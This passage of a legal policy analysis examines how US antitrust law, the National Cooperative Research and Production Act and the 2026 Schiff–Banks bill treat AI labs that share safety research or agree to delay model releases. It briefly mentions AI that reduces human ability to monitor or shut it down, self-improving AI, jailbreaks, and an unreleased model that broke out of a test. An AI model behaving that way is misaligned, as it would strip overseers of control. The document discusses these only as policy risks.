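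Open publication would address much of that objection. The laboratory could not publish a working jailbreak immediately, but it could delay publication by, say, 60 days and send the fix to members and every other affected developer at the same time. Licensing its tools on equal terms would also give smaller companies tools they could not afford to build, a benefit to competition that a court can recognize.

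The members would also need other benefits, such as being able to try a safeguard on three families of models and learn whether it works outside the company that invented it. At the last step of the rule of reason, the plaintiff could reply that an independent institute, under a separate contract with each lab, could run the same tests without letting competitors see one another's unreleased models. That is a serious alternative, at least for the evaluations. Unless the members can explain why their own employees have to do the testing, they should leave it to an institute and keep the joint staff for methods and tools.

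A laboratory with these safeguards would probably survive review under the rule of reason, even if its members led the industry. A laboratory that absorbed its members' safety teams and kept its results private could well fail that review.

### Should the labs file?

The direct cost of filing is negligible for companies spending $300 million a year on joint research. Lawyers who advised against filing would worry about what it might lead to.

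They might worry that publicity would attract a lawsuit. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone sues over the laboratory's research, and one such plaintiff in ten wins. The loss is $200 million and the defense costs $20 million. Leaving aside the plaintiff's legal fees, the members' expected cost without a notification is

5% × ($20 million + 10% × $600 million) = $4 million a year

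With a notification on file, a winning plaintiff recovers about $243 million, including five years of interest, so each suit costs the members $44.3 million on average. Filing is worthwhile unless it raises the yearly chance of a suit above 9 percent, nearly double the chance without filing. Filing seems more likely to lower the chance, because a plaintiff would have much less to win. The saving would disappear if the harm came from conduct the Act excludes, such as an agreement on release dates.

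A plaintiff could use the published notice to learn who the members are and what they are working on, but the restriction in section 4305(g) would make the notice harder to use as proof of a conspiracy. The contract is more revealing, and a plaintiff could normally obtain it during the lawsuit whether or not the members had filed a notice.

Filing also brings the laboratory to the agencies' attention at an awkward time. Yildirim reports that on the day Lehane spoke, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. The laboratory would be asking for neither by filing, but Ferguson's staff would receive the notification. That is a good reason to draft it carefully, but not to avoid filing, because three leading labs could hardly keep a joint laboratory secret for long.

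The purpose clause may also become outdated, because safety research changes quickly. A laboratory that starts with tests may be running safeguards a year later. Members who assume that the first filing covers everything could be worse off than members who know they have no protection. The simplest remedy is to require the laboratory's director to check each new project against the notification before approving it.

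The advice might differ for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are already defendants in the suit Huamani covered for the Associated Press, in which subscribers allege a slowdown. A filing now could not limit damages on those claims. The companies' lawyers might also hesitate to publish a new description of joint work while the case continues, but if the companies filed more than 90 days after signing, they would lose the chance to limit damages in later suits.

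The labs could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the Department intends to challenge a proposed venture. Unlike a notification, the letter gives an opinion on the conduct itself, but it does not limit damages or bind private plaintiffs. It doesn't rule out later enforcement either, though Singh thinks it makes that much less likely. Just Security objects that such reviews often take months, although the Department expedited several for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Since the labs could not count on a fast review, they should file the notification on time and request the letter separately.

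## The 2026 Schiff and Banks bill compared with the Act

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would give AI labs a complete defense to antitrust claims when they warn one another about a dangerous AI capability or agree to hold back a model. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and two House members introduced a companion bill the same day. The bill would make some conduct lawful, whereas the National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits what a notified venture pays if it loses a lawsuit. To use the bill's defense, companies would have to prove why they acted, which the existing law does not require.

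### Six covered risks

The bill applies only to cooperation on a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". It lists six:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distills, weaponizes or develops AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health likely to follow.
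4. AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits one of the four countries.

The bill's list of covered risks leaves out much ordinary safety work. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI tested how often Claude made up facts, and Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models would help people make drugs. Neither risk is covered, nor is the risk of a chatbot encouraging self-harm. Testing for all three can qualify under the Act, because section 4301(a)(6) lists kinds of activity without limiting which dangers the research may address.

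### Sharing information and assistance

The bill's sharing exemption protects two or more companies that "provide or exchange information or assistance" about a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. The companies don't need a contract and don't have to notify anyone.

The exemption would help a researcher who discovers a jailbreak and phones a startup whose model has the same weakness. Under the Act, that researcher may have no contract to perform and so no statutory right to have the call judged under the rule of reason. The exemption would also help with shared computing, the project that fits the Act least well. Because hardware counts as assistance, a large lab could lend a small one existing chips to test a model for knowledge of biological weapons.

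A company that receives information or help must use it for security and have "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. If a lab told three rivals how its unreleased model broke out of a test, each would have to keep the details from the people who plan its products.

The bill is stricter than the Act about sharing cost information. Its sharing exemption does not permit "exchanges of price or cost information", even if the research requires them. Three labs that want to compare how much computing their jailbreak filters use could rely on the Act's exception in section 4301(b)(1), but the bill might not protect them.

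### Agreements to delay

The bill's delay exemption covers the conduct that section 4301(b) excludes from the Act. Companies could agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI, as long as their exclusive purpose was to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill has no waiting period or approval step, so the restriction could begin as soon as they sent the notice.

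The sponsors' descriptions of the bill obscure its delay exemption. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says companies must notify the Department before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires notice only for delays and limits. The summary also lists boycotts among what stays illegal, but the bill's sentence on boycotts, price fixing and market division applies only to the sharing exemption. The drafters may have left it out of the delay exemption because an agreement to withhold a product can itself look like a boycott. Neither the summary nor the press release from Senator Jim Banks' office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), mentions that companies could agree to delay a model.

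Some delays would fit the exemption easily. For example, if one lab's model can design a pathogen, three labs could agree to hold back similar models until they have a working filter. An industry-wide slowdown would be harder to fit, but perhaps not impossible. Amodei's case for pacing rests partly on AI speeding up its own development, which resembles the fifth risk. But the labs would have to show that this creates a substantial risk of one of the listed harms, and a general worry about speed would not be enough.

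The bill would probably not help the four companies in *Buist*, because its delay exemption requires notice before the delay starts, and they could not have given notice under a law that did not exist.

### What companies would have to prove

Both exemptions are affirmative defenses, so the companies must prove it is more likely than not that they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with a covered risk. The bill defines "exclusive" to allow other purposes if they account for no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action.

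That test could be hard to meet for companies whose safety measures also make them money. Labs that shut out a foreign distiller protect national security and also get rid of a cheap competitor. Labs that pause together save the cost of racing one another. They could argue that a benefit they did not seek is not a purpose, but a plaintiff would want to search their executives' emails for evidence that they did seek it. A judge could rarely settle that question at the start of a case, so the bill might not spare the labs the long lawsuit their lawyers fear.

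The Act offers less protection, but a venture can be surer of getting it. Suppose a court finds that a joint project unlawfully cost buyers $200 million. If the labs had notified the venture and the conduct fell within the notification, they would owe about $243 million, including five years of interest. If they relied only on the bill, they would owe nothing if the defense succeeded and $600 million if it failed. With *p* as the chance that the defense succeeds, the two are equal when

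(1 − *p*) × $600 million = $243 million, or *p* ≈ 60%

Below 60 percent, a notification is worth more than the bill. The bill leaves the Act in place, so the labs could use both for joint research. If their defense failed, they would still owe only actual damages for conduct within the notification. If it failed in a case about a pause, they would owe treble damages, because a notification would not protect them.

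The Attorney General could also seek an injunction. Even if the companies proved a good purpose, a court could still stop them if the government showed that their conduct was "reasonably likely" to increase the covered risks overall. For example, the government might argue that a pause by American labs would let a less careful Chinese lab take the lead. The judge would then have to decide a question about AI risk, not competition, and would probably depend heavily on the government's experts.

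### The bill and the Act side by side

| | The Act | Bill: sharing exemption | Bill: delay exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Joint research, testing, production and information exchange on any subject, but not limits on members' own products | Information and assistance about six security risks | Agreements to delay or limit AI because of the same six risks |
| Formality | A contract for the rule of reason; a written agreement starts the filing deadline | None | None apart from the notice |
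| Notice | Optional, up to 90 days after the written agreement; needed only for the limit on damages | None | Required before the delay starts |
| Burden of proof | The plaintiff proves harm to competition | The companies prove good faith and exclusive purpose | The same |
| Remedy left | Actual damages with interest if notified, injunctions, government cases | If the defense succeeds, only a government injunction against conduct that raises the risks; if it fails, everything, including treble damages | The same |
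| Publicity | A short notice in the Federal Register names the members | None | The notice stays secret |

As the last row shows, the bill exempts the notice of a delay from the Freedom of Information Act and lets the Department use the notice only for the injunctions described above. Customers might therefore never learn that several labs had agreed to hold back the model they were waiting for.

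There is good reason to keep some of the notice secret, since it may describe a dangerous capability that nobody has fixed, but that reason doesn't apply to the companies' names or the length of the delay. Congress could require the Department to publish those, much as section 4305(b) does for notified ventures. Shapiro and Willig justified limiting damages on the ground that a notified venture has given up secrecy. Under the bill, companies that delay a model would keep their secrecy and still be exempt from all damages.

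### The cybersecurity law of 2015

The sharing exemption follows the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private companies exchange information about cyber threats, and help one another deal with them, without violating antitrust law (6 U.S.C. 1503(e)). According to Schnabel and Crane in Just Security, the Justice Department and the FTC found in 2014 that some companies hesitated to share such information because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies issued a reassuring statement that April, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed the cybersecurity exemption 20 months later. Schnabel and Crane concede that the law may not have greatly changed what companies were allowed to do, but say it made the rules far clearer. They give no figures on whether companies shared more afterwards.

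The 2015 law on which the bill is modeled does not permit exchanges of "customer lists, or information regarding future competitive planning" (6 U.S.C. 1507(e)), but the bill leaves both items out of the matching sentence. Leaving out customer lists makes sense, because labs may need to compare suspicious accounts to detect distillation. Why labs would need to discuss their competitive plans is less clear, although a warning about an unreleased model can easily reveal some of them.

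The other departure is the delay exemption, which has no counterpart in the 2015 law. The cybersecurity law is therefore a precedent for only half of the bill. Unlike agreeing to a delay, telling a rival about a hacker doesn't reduce what a company sells.

It is unclear whether the 2015 law is still in force. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November, but only temporarily. In July 2026, both sponsors' offices described sharing cyber threat information as permitted under current law. The uncertainty matters for the bill because the bill has no expiry date but takes its definition of "antitrust laws", which includes state laws, from the 2015 law. Copying the definition into the bill would be safer.

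### The attempt to use the defense bill

Supporters first tried to attach the exemption to the annual defense policy bill. On June 18, 2026, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, submitted an early version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Schiff and Banks submitted a similar amendment in the Senate on July 13. According to the Congressional Record, the Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", which left it available for later but did not adopt it.

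The text became more favorable to companies between June and July. Latta's amendment required notice to both the FTC and the Attorney General, and either could take away the exemption by determining that the companies were in bad faith or were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill leaves out the FTC and gives no one this power. Latta's version protected exchanges of information and assistance for "coordinating strategies" on a delay, but did not clearly protect the agreement itself. The July bill expressly protects companies that "enter into agreements". The bill became stricter in one respect, since the risk of harm from AI that improves itself must now be "substantial", where "reasonable" was enough before.

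*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the exemption survived later negotiations or what became of Latta's amendment.

The separate bills, S. 5105 and H.R. 9914, do not seem to have advanced. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists nine cosponsors for the House bill, five Republicans and four Democrats, but no action on either bill after the day it was introduced. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

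### The case for the bill

Schnabel and Crane, whose Law Reform Institute advised the sponsors, make the fullest argument for the bill and openly defend the delay exemption. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model only to selected partners, which also made the model harder for Chinese labs to distill. This restriction works only while no other lab sells a comparable model, because a distiller needs access to just one. Several labs might therefore have to restrict their releases together, and a court could treat that as an output restriction.

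Their other example is government testing. An executive order asks labs to voluntarily let the government review a new model for 30 days before release. A lab that allowed 90 days would fall two months behind its rivals, so each might agree only if the others did. This is a good case for an exemption because the delay is short and has a clear end, though the government could also solve the problem by asking every lab for 90 days.

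The other supporters listed by the sponsors talk almost entirely about information sharing. They range from the Heritage Foundation to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and Google is the only frontier lab the sponsors name. Gail Slater, who led the Antitrust Division in 2025 and is now at the think tank American Compass, accepted that information sharing between rivals "can create competition risk" but called the exemption well crafted. None of the statements in the release from Senator Jim Banks's office mentions delaying a model, so they are weak evidence of support for that part of the bill.

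### The case against it

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected in September to companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He said they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and added that the president would set AI policy. In October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration applied the term "moat-digging" to the companies' request for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

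These objections apply more to the delay exemption than to sharing. The bill imposes no regulation that would burden a new competitor, and smaller developers could use it too. The administration promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, so it might well accept a bill limited to sharing, though it does not seem to have taken a public position on this bill.

Hanley and Rao, who called the request a ruse, propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. OpenAI has also weakened the case for urgency by saying that it needs no waiver to work with Anthropic and Google. But a company already doing joint work has an obvious reason to call it lawful, and the director of the Frontier Model Forum has testified that its members avoided even discussing how to counter distillation. The labs may be getting different legal advice, or the same advice about different projects.

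Antitrust specialists are skeptical of exemptions in general. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate their releases. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that new technology could make a statutory exemption obsolete and that short-term politics could shape it, whereas guidance is easier to change or withdraw. The Chamber doesn't name the experts or say how many there were, so the panel offers informed opinion but isn't a proper survey.

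The expert who warned about obsolescence also rejected the view that existing principles are enough. The expert argued that this view invites agencies and courts to offset harm to competition with safety benefits, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. But the same objection applies to agency guidance. If the Supreme Court has left the choice between competition and safety to Congress, only a statute could make a true pause lawful.

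### Other ways to close the gaps

Congress could amend the Act instead. In a March 2026 Lawfare article, Felstead suggested that Congress "amend existing frameworks" to protect safety work, or copy the cybersecurity exemption. The Act is an obvious framework to amend. For the Act to cover a pause, Congress would have to add exceptions to at least three of the exclusions, 4301(b)(2), (b)(3) and (b)(6), because any one of them is enough to exclude a restriction.

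The labs would then get the rule of reason and, if they notified, the limit on damages. They could still lose, since under *Professional Engineers* a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. Congress could deal with that by adding safety to the factors courts must consider under section 4302. A smaller amendment would help informal cooperation. If section 4302 protected conduct in "conducting a joint venture", as section 4304 does, researchers would no longer need a contract to be sure of the rule of reason.

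An amended Act would give labs less than the bill would, but it would be fairer to everyone else because the public would know who had agreed to what, and anyone the agreement unlawfully harmed could still recover their losses. Felstead does not want to give AI labs "a general dispensation from antitrust law", and this amendment would be much narrower than that.

The agencies could act without Congress. In February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) called a welcome step. RAND, the Mercatus Center and several other groups asked them to address AI security, and Felstead wants them to explain in the guidelines when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. By early August the agencies had issued nothing on the subject, and it is unclear whether they have since. ICLE argues that legal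 uncertainty does most of its harm by leading companies to narrow, delay or never begin collaborations. Guidelines might encourage some of these collaborations, but nobody can count them, so it would be hard to tell whether the guidelines had worked.

Labs with a specific plan could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for its equivalent, an advisory opinion. Several of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panelists favored this, though one stressed that replies would have to come quickly and another doubted that today's agencies would handle the requests well.

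| Route | Gap in the Act it would close | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Bill: sharing exemption | Informal cooperation may not meet the contract requirement in 4302 | Proof of purpose; safety work outside the six risks |
| Bill: delay exemption | 4301(b) excludes pauses | Proof of purpose; treble damages if the defense fails |
| Amending the Act | Either of the above, depending on the amendment | Actual damages and injunctions |
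| New agency guidelines | The Act does not tell labs what the agencies would challenge | Suits by customers and states |
| Business review letter | A notification brings no opinion on whether a venture is lawful | Suits by customers and states; months of waiting |

A business review letter has one advantage over the bill's secret notice: customers could read what the labs had proposed, because the Department's rules (28 CFR 50.6) normally make both the request and the reply public. For the same reason, a letter would suit a planned testing program much better than a newly discovered danger that the labs needed to keep secret.
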